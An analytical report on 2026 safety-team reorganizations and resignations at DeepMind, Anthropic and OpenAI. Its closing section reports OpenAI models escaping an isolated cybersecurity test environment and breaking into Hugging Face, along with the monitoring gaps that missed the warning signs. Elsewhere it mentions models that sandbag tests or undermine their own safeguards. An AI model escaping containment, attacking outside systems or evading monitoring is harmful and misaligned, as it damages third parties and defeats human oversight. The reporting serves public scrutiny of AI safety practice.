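Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned in June 2026 over Google's April agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to reconsider the deal. Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes a long campaign against it inside the company, including an appeal to Jeff Dean over lunch and a direct message to Pichai. Because Turner resigned over how customers might use the technology, his departure should not count as evidence that DeepMind neglected safety research.

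The same deal prompted a group of DeepMind staff in London to start forming a union in May. Google declined to recognize it voluntarily. On 12 November, two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). About 1,000 people would qualify for membership. Google said it had listened to employees on both sides and acted in good faith.

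A third dispute is about whether employees may criticize the company. Many DeepMind employees had signed contracts that forbade it, and dozens joined an internal discussion about the clause, according to a Washington Post report from November summarized in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). One employee said that even if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Google said it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed the contracts for new staff, according to *Google DeepMind* (Radar Digital, 2026). Researchers wanted it to change the old contracts too.

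OpenAI's old exit agreements, which threatened the loss of equity, had a similar effect. DeepMind's clause seems to carry a less definite threat, and Google may never have used it. But someone thinking of leaving cannot be sure of that, so saying nothing is much safer.

### Anthropic

#### Mrinank Sharma's resignation

Mrinank Sharma joined Anthropic in August 2023 and led the Safeguards Research team from its creation in early 2025. Landymore reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that Sharma had studied why AI models flatter their users, developed defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and written one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

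Sharma resigned on 9 February 2026 and posted the letter to colleagues on X. Its most quoted line was that "the world is in peril", and many headlines included only that. The next sentence extends the danger beyond AI and bioweapons to "a whole series of interconnected crises", as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk* reported.

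Sharma comes closest to criticizing Anthropic in the letter when he writes that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our ..." and that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He gives no example of a decision he disagreed with, so this could refer to product deadlines, competition with other labs, fundraising, or the ordinary difficulty of living up to one's principles. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) stated that Sharma "didn't specify why he was leaving", but still presented his exit as part of a conflict between safety researchers and executives who wanted revenue.

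Sharma also praised Anthropic, and the letter has four footnotes and ends with a poem. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mocked the letter and reported that Sharma planned to become "invisible" and study poetry. People who plan to start a rival lab or campaign for new laws do not usually describe their plans this way. A personal change of direction explains at least as much of the letter as a dispute over safety does.

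Sharma's departure was a change of leader. The letter suggests that the head of an important safety team saw a gap between Anthropic's values and its behavior, but it is not evidence that the company cut the team's budget or moved its staff. It is unknown how large the gap was or whether it had anything to do with products.

#### The Anthropic Institute

On 11 March, a month after Sharma left, Anthropic announced the Anthropic Institute (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Co-founder Jack Clark would lead it, with the new title of Head of Public Benefit. It started with about 30 people from three existing research teams, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*.

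The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what AI models can do. In one project, it used Claude, Anthropic's model, to search the Firefox browser's code for security flaws, and then tested whether Claude could work out how to exploit them without human help. The Societal Impacts team studies how people use AI. The Economic Research team tracks AI's effects on jobs and the wider economy.

Anthropic also planned new work on forecasting AI progress and on the ways powerful AI will interact with the legal system. It hired Matt Botvinick, formerly of DeepMind, to lead research on AI and the rule of law, and the economist Anton Korinek to study how AI could change economic activity. Zoë Hitzig, who had resigned from OpenAI two days after Sharma left Anthropic, joined to connect the economic research with model training.

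This list has a lot in common with the subjects OpenAI's AGI Readiness team covered before OpenAI split them up. Anthropic was now putting similar subjects together under a founder.

#### Protection or public relations?

The Institute probably protects exploratory research, because most of its subjects have no obvious launch date and product managers can't as easily borrow staff from a separate unit. Clark's standing as a founder should also help him argue for computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team lacked that authority after Ilya Sutskever stopped coming to work.

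The researchers also keep their access to Anthropic's private information, whereas Brundage and Cunningham lost access to OpenAI's when they left. Anthropic promised to use this access to report "candidly" on what it was learning, and said the results would influence how the whole company acted.

The Institute's stated goal is "to tell the world what we're learning", and the worry is that it will choose research that makes a good story. Anthropic was hiring analysts to connect different parts of the research and "broadcast our work to the world". It announced the Institute together with an expansion of its Public Policy team and its first office in Washington. A finding that Anthropic should slow down would be much less convenient for the company than a study of how dangerous its newest model is. Such a study can be excellent research and still suit the company, because customers also learn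 from it how capable the model is and lawmakers see that Anthropic takes the danger seriously.

Anthropic kept the Institute separate from its lobbyists. The Public Policy team has its own head, Sarah Heck, and works on subjects where the company has already settled its position, such as export controls and transparency. At OpenAI, the economists reportedly answer to the executive who directs lobbying, and Google put its responsibility team in the division that handles public policy. Anthropic's separation would matter less if the same executive approved both teams' publications, and the company did not explain who would review the Institute's work.

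It also did not say whether the Institute could object to a launch. This matters most for the Frontier Red Team, whose findings about dangerous capabilities could be a reason to delay a model. If the team mainly writes for the public, its warnings may come too late to affect launch decisions. Hitzig's job suggests that Anthropic wanted at least some of the Institute's work to influence its models directly.

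On balance, the structure looks more like a way to protect research than public relations, but it is new, and a good structure can still produce research that flatters the company. The best evidence of independence would be a report from the Institute that clearly hurt Anthropic's business or contradicted its lobbying. The Institute left out Anthropic's alignment researchers, so it is little help in judging how the company treats the most technical exploratory safety research.

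#### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and, in a post, accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race toward superintelligence. More than 100 million people or accounts viewed the post within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). By comparison, Sharma's letter had received about a million views in two days, and Jan Leike's criticism of "shiny products" 6.1 million.

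Lichtenberg thought the difference had more to do with timing than with the argument. By September, most Americans opposed new data centers and politicians of both parties had become critical of the AI industry, so the public was ready for the message. As a claim spreads, people also find it more plausible because they keep seeing it. The number of views is therefore not evidence of whether Coxon was right.

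The response from inside Anthropic is better evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, publicly supported Coxon. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, who also do safety research there, agreed with the account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

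They objected to the race between companies and the lack of a plan, and these objections did not depend on how Anthropic had organized its teams. A lab could protect its exploratory researchers from product deadlines and still build dangerous systems faster than those researchers could learn to control them.

### How the four companies compare

| Company | Type of change | Evidence | Company's answer |
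|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Automation of product risk reviews | Strong for the plan, from internal documents; weak for its effects | People still handle complex cases |
| xAI | Apparent lack of a separate safety team | Two anonymous former employees and Kim's lawsuit; Musk did not dispute the main point | Safety is everyone's job |
| Google DeepMind | Grouping of safety teams in 2024; transfer of the responsibility team in 2026; tighter publication rules | Strong for the transfer, from an internal email; good for the rules, from seven scientists | Responsibility teams work better together; the lab still publishes hundreds of papers |
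| Anthropic | Change of leader in Safeguards Research; three research teams grouped into an institute | Strong for the institute, from the company; Sharma's reasons are unclear | The institute will report candidly |

Of the four cases, xAI's is the most similar to the end of Superalignment, though the match is not close. The accounts suggest that safety work at xAI largely disappeared, but they do not show how large the team had been or whether it ever did exploratory research. Google's transfer of 90 people is the largest documented move, and it mainly raises questions about release testing.

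Journalists have found out the least about how Meta and xAI organize safety. In August 2026, however, the head of the testing company Artificial Analysis told Nolan that both had models ahead of the strongest one Google had released. How they organize safety is therefore at least as important as how Google does it.

Fewer public resignations do not necessarily mean that a company treats its safety staff better. Anthropic had two widely read farewells in 2026, and three current researchers endorsed the harsher one. But employees who expected punishment would not have agreed in public that their company had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Their openness counts in Anthropic's favor, even though what they described is alarming.

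DeepMind looks calmer when judged by how many safety researchers have publicly accused it of neglecting their work. But its staff had signed contracts forbidding criticism, and those who objected to the clause spoke to the Washington Post anonymously. The relative lack of public accusations probably reflects both caution and real contentment, since DeepMind's research groups have kept their place in the lab for years. Outsiders could better judge how much each contributes if Google released current staff from the old clause.

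## February 2026: OpenAI disbands its Mission Alignment team

When Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he was handing some of the AGI Readiness team's projects to Mission Alignment, a new team under Joshua Achiam. Mission Alignment lasted about sixteen months. In February 2026, Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded it "in recent weeks" and moved its seven employees to other teams. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist".

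Mission Alignment was not the team that did OpenAI's technical alignment research, though some reports treated its disbanding as a repeat of the Superalignment team's. OpenAI described the team more accurately but probably understated its work.

### What Mission Alignment did

Sam Altman announced Achiam's new job on 25 September 2024, the day Mira Murati and two research leaders said they were leaving. Achiam had joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017 and then worked there as an AI safety researcher. Altman wrote that Achiam would work across the company "to ensure that we get all pieces (and culture) right" for it to succeed at its mission. He did not mention research or model testing in that sentence. Coverage of the announcement also misstated Achiam's job. Telangana Today quoted Altman's sentence but called Achiam the company's chief scientist, a post Jakub Pachocki held.

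The Mission Alignment team's job was to keep the company, rather than its models, true to OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The name was easy to misunderstand because OpenAI also had a separate research team called Alignment. Several reports in February 2026 described the disbanded team in words taken from the Alignment team's job advertisement.

Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, wrote that OpenAI had formed the team to keep its models "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values". Panda also described the team as the second core safety unit that OpenAI had disbanded, after Superalignment. That count should at least have included AGI Readiness, which was closer to Mission Alignment in subject matter than Superalignment was.

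OpenAI told TechCrunch that the change was a routine reorganization. According to Data Phoenix, the company described Mission Alignment as a support function that explained OpenAI's mission and the effects of AI to employees and the public, and said the staff were doing similar work in their new jobs. Achiam's biography on an OpenAI event page is partly consistent with this description, saying that he supported the company in "defining and evangelizing the mission".

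But Achiam described doing more than communications work. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), a recorded talk from late February, he said that as head of Mission Alignment he had focused on how AI might affect international security, how charities could use AI to help people, and what new kinds of risk might fall outside existing safety frameworks. The last is exploratory safety research, and the AGI Readiness team had studied similar questions.

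A team that only promoted the mission would not have needed a safety researcher to think about dangers that the company's rules did not yet cover. However, Achiam was talking about his own interests, and the seven employees may have spent most of their time on internal events and explanatory writing. Press reports did not say where they went, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them kept working on those dangers. Any projects that had come over from AGI Readiness lost their team for the second time in a year and a half.

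OpenAI's technical alignment research continued in other teams. OpenAI wrote in *Hello World*, the first post on its alignment researchers' blog, that it had "dedicated research teams for alignment and safety" and was hiring for both the Alignment and Safety Systems teams. It added that such research was "the shared work of many teams". Musk had said something similar to explain why xAI needed no safety department, but OpenAI was describing work that other employees did in addition to specialist teams. Those teams outlasted Mission Alignment. In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganization.

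The same confusion led to a more serious claim that July. In the Chinese business report *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, 吕 (2026) wrote that Achiam had lost a right to review new products before launch when OpenAI moved him out of Mission Alignment. If true, this would mean OpenAI had removed a check on its releases. But the claim is probably wrong. 吕 gave no source, and neither Altman's announcement nor Achiam's account of the job mentions such a right. The Preparedness Framework also assigns the review of catastrophic risks to the Safety Advisory Group.

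The phrase "routine reorganization" does little to explain why OpenAI ended the team. OpenAI could have wanted to save money or decided that the team had achieved little, or Achiam could have wanted to stop managing people. No former member has publicly complained of product pressure. Like AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment was vulnerable because OpenAI could break it up without delaying a launch.

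### A futurist with one colleague

*Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, which Achiam wrote for a newsletter from OpenAI's global affairs division, said that in his new role he would support the company's mission by studying how the world would change in response to AI, including what could go wrong. He named one colleague, Jason Pruet, a physicist who had worked in the US national laboratories, the Department of Energy and the intelligence community. Panda noted that it was unclear whether Achiam would build a new team.

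Achiam called the role "novel and experimental" in the February talk. He and Pruet hoped to publish a piece every two weeks or so on AI's long-term effects on society, the economy, security or science. None of this work had to be ready for a product launch, so Achiam had much of the freedom that exploratory researchers want.

One of his main subjects was test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer. A model that can "think" for longer often gives a better answer. Achiam compared this to chess, where a program that looks ten moves ahead will probably always beat one that looks only five moves ahead. If governments come to rely on AI for strategic advice, a country with far more chips might plan better than its rivals. Each country would then want at least as much computing power as the others, and one that fell far behind might feel threatened. Achiam wanted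 researchers to study how to calm such a contest before it escalated, as strategists had done for nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s.

He had already co-written a paper on AI and international security with Pruet, Anna Makanju and Jonathan Reiber. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, summarized its argument in the same newsletter. According to her summary, experts disagree so widely about how fast AI will improve that the uncertainty itself is dangerous, because governments may miscalculate. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, since rivals can use the time to learn by doing. A gap can also open between what AI systems can do and what armies and ministries use them for, and if it closes suddenly, the balance of power could shift faster than planners expect.

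This serious long-range work is a reason not to dismiss the post as an empty title. Two people can read, consult experts and write, but they would have to borrow staff to run a large experiment on OpenAI's models or a study like the economists' analysis of 1.5 million conversations. Judging by his own description, Achiam also had little formal influence over the company's decisions. He said he liked to join internal discussions about how OpenAI's technology would enter the world, give his "two cents" and argue for the public interest. Asked how close the company was to AGI, he gave his own view but told the audience that OpenAI's researchers were the real authorities.

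Achiam also depended on other people at OpenAI to present his ideas. The global affairs division, which handles the company's lobbying, published his introduction, and one of its employees interviewed him for the February talk. In the talk, Achiam described the race for computing power partly as a danger and said he favored new or larger social safety nets in case AI changed the economy too quickly. Whoever wrote the summary on the event page presented the race as a reason to invest in computing power, and left out both the safety nets and the need to prevent escalation. OpenAI was not hiding anything, since the full transcript is on the same page, but the summary was much closer to what a company building data centers would want lawmakers to hear.

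### Achiam leaves in July

Achiam held the post for less than six months. On 8 July he announced that he would leave OpenAI on the 24th, after nine years there, according to 秦 (2026), *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职*, in the Chinese outlet The Paper. He said that he had no particular reason for leaving, but that he had been thinking about it for a long time and the moment felt right. He wrote that the whole world had now glimpsed what almost no one outside the frontier labs used to know, so he could also work for the mission outside them.

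Brundage had also thought he could do more from outside, but he had named specific obstacles at OpenAI, such as limits on what he could publish, while Achiam named none. In his farewell, Achiam was hopeful about a peaceful and very prosperous future, and he ended with a line about safe AGI.

吕 nevertheless called Achiam's exit typical of the flight of safety staff from OpenAI, and cited unnamed people in the industry who blamed the company's push for revenue before its planned stock market listing. That may describe the company correctly, but Achiam did not give that explanation. He might have been keeping quiet out of loyalty, though he had not always been shy about disagreeing with powerful people. He testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Musk had once called him a jackass in front of colleagues during an argument over AI safety. Several of those colleagues thanked him afterwards,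 including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and he received a golden statue of a jackass with an inscription urging him to keep being one for safety.

OpenAI had not named a successor when the Chinese reports appeared, but it had just started another team for long-range questions. Dean Ball had announced in the Foundation for American Innovation's *That Untravell'd World* (2026) that he would join OpenAI on 6 July as Head of Strategic Futures. His small team would shape frontier AI policy within the company and report to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer.

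Neither man is known to have described Ball as Achiam's replacement, though the dates would fit. Ball got a team and a stated role in company policy, both of which Achiam had lacked since February. So OpenAI was still willing to pay for this kind of thinking in the summer of 2026, but it had not kept one group of people working on it for long.

### Two departures over products

The news that OpenAI had disbanded Mission Alignment came out in the same week as two stories about the company's products and Mrinank Sharma's letter from Anthropic. CNN (2026) described a wave of AI staff "loudly ringing the alarm bell" on their way out, and Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) also grouped the departures at OpenAI and Anthropic. Zoë Hitzig and Ryan Beiermeister, the two people in the product stories, did not belong to Mission Alignment, so their cases do not explain why OpenAI disbanded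 it, but they are evidence of how commercial plans affected other people at the company.

#### Zoë Hitzig and advertising

Hitzig worked at OpenAI for two years and helped guide safety policies and shape how the company built and priced its models. She left on 9 February because OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She explained her reasons in a New York Times essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit."

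She did not object to advertising itself, since models are expensive to run and need funding, but she worried about what people had told ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, users had confided medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, creating what she called an unprecedented "archive of human candor". She wrote that an advertising business built on that archive could manipulate people "in ways we don’t have the tools to understand, let alone prevent."

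OpenAI had promised to label advertisements and to keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig doubted that the promise would last, saying the company was building a business that "creates strong incentives to override its own rules" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2026).

This prediction about OpenAI's behavior could not yet be tested because the advertisements were too new. The sycophancy episode of 2025 makes it more plausible, since advertising would give the company another measure of success that could conflict with users' interests. But OpenAI does not always put commercial incentives first, since it added launch tests after that episode.

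Hitzig's exit is one of the clearest cases of a researcher leaving OpenAI because of its products. Leike had complained about "shiny products" in general, whereas Hitzig objected to one business decision and explained how she expected it to go wrong. She did not say that OpenAI had taken away her team or computing power, and a better reporting line for researchers would not necessarily have resolved her complaint.

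#### Ryan Beiermeister and "adult mode"

Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice president of product policy. In October 2025 Altman announced a planned "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT, and Beiermeister spoke against it, according to TechSpot. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firing in February.

OpenAI told Beiermeister that it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. She told the Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false". OpenAI denied that the firing was related to concerns she had raised at work. Landymore reported that denial under a headline linking the firing to Beiermeister's opposition.

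The order of events fits both accounts. An executive who had criticized a plan of Altman's lost her job about three months later, so it is reasonable to ask whether the criticism played a part. But the colleague's complaint could still be true, and OpenAI could have dismissed her for a genuine personnel reason. Neither side has published the complaint or the findings of any investigation. Until one of them does, the case is too uncertain to count as an example of OpenAI punishing a safety objection.

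## July and August 2026: OpenAI puts safety under research and divides preparedness work

In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research organizations under one vice president. A month later, it disputed a report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team. These changes affected the people who test new models and recommend safeguards, so they mattered more for launches than disbanding the AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams had.

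The executive who announced the merger also wrote that OpenAI was training and releasing models faster, and that this made safety work harder to coordinate. OpenAI had not given this reason in those earlier cases.

### Safety moves under research

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, announced the merger in a memo to staff, which Zeff reported in WIRED on 10 July. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, already a vice president of research and head of alignment, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. She reports to Chen, according to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*.

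Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff the same week that he was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, replaced him as interim head and reports to Glaese.

| Area | Before July 2026 | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety systems | Heidecke, whose manager the press reports do not name | Jain, who reports to Glaese, who reports to Chen |
| Alignment research | Glaese, as vice president of research and head of alignment | Glaese, in her expanded job |
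| Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro, head of Preparedness | Separate leads for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks, all reporting to Jain |

The gap in the first row makes it hard to judge the size of the change. If Heidecke already reported to Chen, the merger added a manager between the safety teams and Chen. If he reported to someone outside research, the safety teams lost a way to reach the company's leaders without going through the research organization.

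Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and took over safety systems in 2024, when Lilian Weng left to help found Thinking Machines Lab. His work included alignment, training methods that reward a model for following written rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. In April 2025 he defended OpenAI's shorter testing times.

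In WIRED's account, he gave no reason for leaving. Zeff wrote that the departure followed the reorganization, so he may have left because he disliked the change or because it made his job smaller. But OpenAI could also have reorganized knowing he was about to leave.

### Chen's two arguments

Chen's first argument was that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them in much shorter cycles, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before."

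Every new flagship model needs tests, safeguards, a system card and a decision from executives, and testers need access to the model well before launch. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra came only eight weeks apart, so OpenAI's safety staff had very little time between the two. If research and safety are separate organizations, an executive above both has to settle disagreements over chips, staff or dates, but Glaese can now settle them herself.

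The argument treats the pace of releases as a given, but OpenAI sets that pace and could also make coordination easier by leaving more time between launches. The passages WIRED quoted do not mention this option.

Chen also argued, in a statement to WIRED, that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions." Testers who first see a model when it is nearly finished can ask for a delay or extra filters, but they can no longer change how researchers trained it.

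The sycophancy episode of 2025 supports this argument, since that problem began in training and OpenAI's launch tests missed it.

### One executive for progress and restraint

According to TNW, critics of the merger argue that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product than one that reports separately. Glaese is now responsible for both the pace of OpenAI's research and the safety of its results.

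If testers want three more weeks with a model but researchers need the same chips for their next training run, a separate head of safety could take the disagreement to a more senior executive, who would hear both sides. Under the merger, Glaese can decide the matter before anyone above her knows about it. She might decide well, but everyone at the company can see a missed research target, while a danger that nobody tested for may not be discovered for months, if ever.

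There are some reasons to discount this objection. Glaese led alignment research before the merger, so OpenAI did not give safety to a manager new to the subject. Someone at OpenAI has also always had to weigh progress against restraint, because the chief executive or a deputy makes the final decision on every launch. Since the merger, one person does this at a lower level as well.

There is also little evidence that the old structure was stricter. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 while Heidecke was still head of safety systems, even though the company said the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behavior compared with earlier ones. The launch may have been justified, because safeguards can make up for a model's faults, but having a separate head of safety did not guarantee a delay.

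Chen offered safety staff an earlier "role" in decisions, but that does not give them the power to block a launch. They may seldom need that power if they can change a model during training. But when they fail to persuade the researchers, they now have to appeal to the researchers' own vice president.

### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The company had distributed the team's work among existing groups, with different teams taking cybersecurity and biological risks, according to a summary of the report in CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the restructuring would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development."

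OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. The spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety."

Two outlets, Engadget and The Next Web, printed the denial. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologized for inaccurate information in the article's first version. The Next Web left its original article unchanged below the denial. It conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first, but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

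#### What both sides accept

According to both accounts, preparedness work continues, with senior staff leading different subjects. Neither side disputes that Scandinaro no longer runs the team. Nobody appears to have lost their job.

#### What they dispute

Engadget and the Financial Times disagree about whether these people still form a team, and probably also about how much changed in July. Engadget understood that Scandinaro's removal as head was the only change. If so, the subject leads were already in place under him, and OpenAI only removed the manager above them. The Financial Times described a larger change, in which OpenAI assigned the work to other groups.

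OpenAI's statement does not settle this, because it names the current leaders but omits how long they have held their jobs and whether the people under them share a budget and goals. Without a shared budget and goals, a "team" could be three groups with the same boss. Brockman's mention of a restructuring fits the newspaper's version slightly better, though he may have meant the merger with research.

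"Disbanded" is therefore too strong for what outsiders can confirm. But the leads report directly to Jain, so OpenAI seems to have left the team without a head of its own, which is a bigger change than replacing its leader.

#### A return to the arrangement of 2025

OpenAI had also divided preparedness work among several teams in the spring of 2025, when Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stepped down as head of preparedness. Less than a year later it hired Scandinaro as the new head, which suggests that it had found some disadvantage in not having one.

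The post also appears in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties. In that document, OpenAI promised to publish material updates, with its reasons, within 30 days. If it drops the post and treats that as a material change, outsiders should find out.

#### Scandinaro's new job

OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. Altman wrote on X that the new head would "prepare for and mitigate" severe risks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Scandinaro held the post for about five months.

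He now works at OpenAI on the implications of recursively self-improving AI. The Next Web described this job as narrower and, by most accounts, harder. The work could well be exploratory research, since it concerns a possible future more than a particular launch. Another employee leads the preparedness work on self-improvement, and OpenAI has not explained how the two jobs relate.

#### The stock market listing and other departures

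OpenAI made these changes while preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at about $1 trillion. According to Engadget, the company called its cuts part of a "streamlining process", and Altman had asked employees to spend less time on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. OpenAI had recently closed Sora, its video app.

The pace of releases, which Chen described himself, is a more likely commercial pressure than investors wanting to cut preparedness work. OpenAI needs that work to launch its models, so investors would have little reason to want it gone. Nobody has quoted Altman as saying that the company treated preparedness as another side quest.

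The Financial Times also reported that Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, had left after less than a year in the job. None of the accounts gives her reasons. Engadget cited her exit and Heidecke's together as a cause of concern about safety, but she did not run model testing or preparedness.

Executives outside safety also left. OpenAI's chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer announced their exits in August, and Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, had stepped down in July for health reasons. A source told Axios that people saw the executive departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders, though the source may not have meant to include the safety staff. Because so many executives were leaving, the number of exits is weak evidence that OpenAI was pushing out safety leaders in particular.

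### Who compares risks across areas

A specialist in biological weapons or hacking can know more about the subject than a general manager could. The Next Web added that a central risk team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed", and that many security organizations have moved such work closer to their engineers.

Someone still has to compare the results, because OpenAI has a limited number of testers and must decide which danger deserves a slower and more expensive investigation. The dangers can also combine. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes a model that is good at hacking and can work for a long time without human direction. Such a model might get around the company's own monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose track of every other risk. A cyber specialist would measure the hacking, but the consequences would extend to the biological and self-improvement work.

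Jain is the most junior manager known to oversee all three areas, and she also runs the rest of safety systems. In July, OpenAI called her the interim head and was looking for a permanent one. In August, its spokesperson called her "our head of safety", so it is unclear whether she had been given the job permanently.

The Safety Advisory Group makes the formal comparison. Under the framework, testers report their results in a Capabilities Report, which the group uses to judge whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. If it has, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards. The group may then recommend a launch, ask for more evidence, or suggest other conditions, such as giving the model to fewer people. It also approves OpenAI's description of how each danger could lead to severe harm.

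This step remains after the division of the Preparedness team, but it may be harder to do well because the group depends on what others write for it. A single team can present the three areas on the same scale and point out how they interact. Three leads working separately may miss those interactions, even if each writes an excellent report.

Sandhini Agarwal, who led the group in the spring of 2025, also left OpenAI in July, Axios reported. The group has one-year terms, so she may no longer have been its chair, or a member, when she left. Within about a month, OpenAI had announced Heidecke's exit, moved Scandinaro and lost Agarwal. Together, the three knew a great deal about how the company had made these decisions.

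The group continued to exist. In October 2026, three former safety employees addressed an open letter to the group and the board's Safety and Security Committee as bodies responsible for overseeing safety (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

In its statement, OpenAI also did not name anyone responsible for the framework's "research categories." The three leads match the three dangers that the framework tracks at every launch. The research categories include models that deliberately do badly on tests and models that undermine their own safeguards, and either ability could make the results in all three tracked areas unreliable. Glaese's alignment researchers may cover some of these categories, and the merger could help with that.

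### Who can stop a launch

Neither Jain nor the Safety Advisory Group can stop a launch. The chief executive or "a person designated by them" still makes that decision, subject to the board, whose safety committee can demand information.

The July 2026 changes did not alter these written powers, but they could affect how the powers work in practice, because the framework does not require the designated person to come from outside research. Altman could delegate a launch decision to Chen or Glaese, who would then rule on objections from their own staff. There is no evidence that he has done so.

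Other employees have a few weaker protections. They can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendation, and they can report suspected violations of the policy. These rights make it harder for a manager to hide a warning, although someone still has to know to ask for the summary.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

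Commentators were quick to connect the incident with OpenAI's reorganizations, but the order of events rules out the simplest explanations.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees early warning signs |
| 8 to 13 July | Main period of the incident |
| 10 July | WIRED reports the merger and Heidecke's exit |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 20 and 21 July | OpenAI finds that its models were responsible and says so publicly |
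| End of July | OpenAI disbands the Preparedness team, according to the Financial Times |
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses some work on Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI denies disbanding the team and promises to revise the Preparedness Framework |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra "critical" for cybersecurity |

The Preparedness changes came after the incident, so they cannot have caused it. The merger is also an unlikely cause, because the warning signs appeared about six weeks before the merger became public. Chen is equally unlikely to have proposed the merger in response to the break-in, because OpenAI did not yet know that its models had committed it.

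#### Why the warnings did not reach the right people

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) conceded that some early signals should have led to a faster response. One team had noticed misbehavior in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how serious it was.

This failure happened when OpenAI still had a separate head of safety systems and a head of Preparedness. It looks like the sort of coordination problem Chen had in mind, so it gives his first argument some support. But OpenAI did not say which team saw the signs. If researchers saw them and failed to tell the security staff, moving safety under research might not have helped.

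OpenAI had also protected some of its internal tests less well than its launched products, partly because testers deliberately reduce a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. It already monitored many training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI said the improved monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in.

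Still, the gap matters to the larger dispute about product-aligned safety work. A company that plans its safeguards around launches can overlook a model it never intends to sell. An unreleased research model caused most of the damage in July, and it had no launch date to prompt a final check.

OpenAI asked METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, to analyze the incident. Their 91-page report covers only the events of 7 to 13 July, as OpenAI had requested, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. It therefore does not cover the warning signs in May, and the explanation of why those signs did not reach the right people comes from OpenAI.

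#### What OpenAI said it would change

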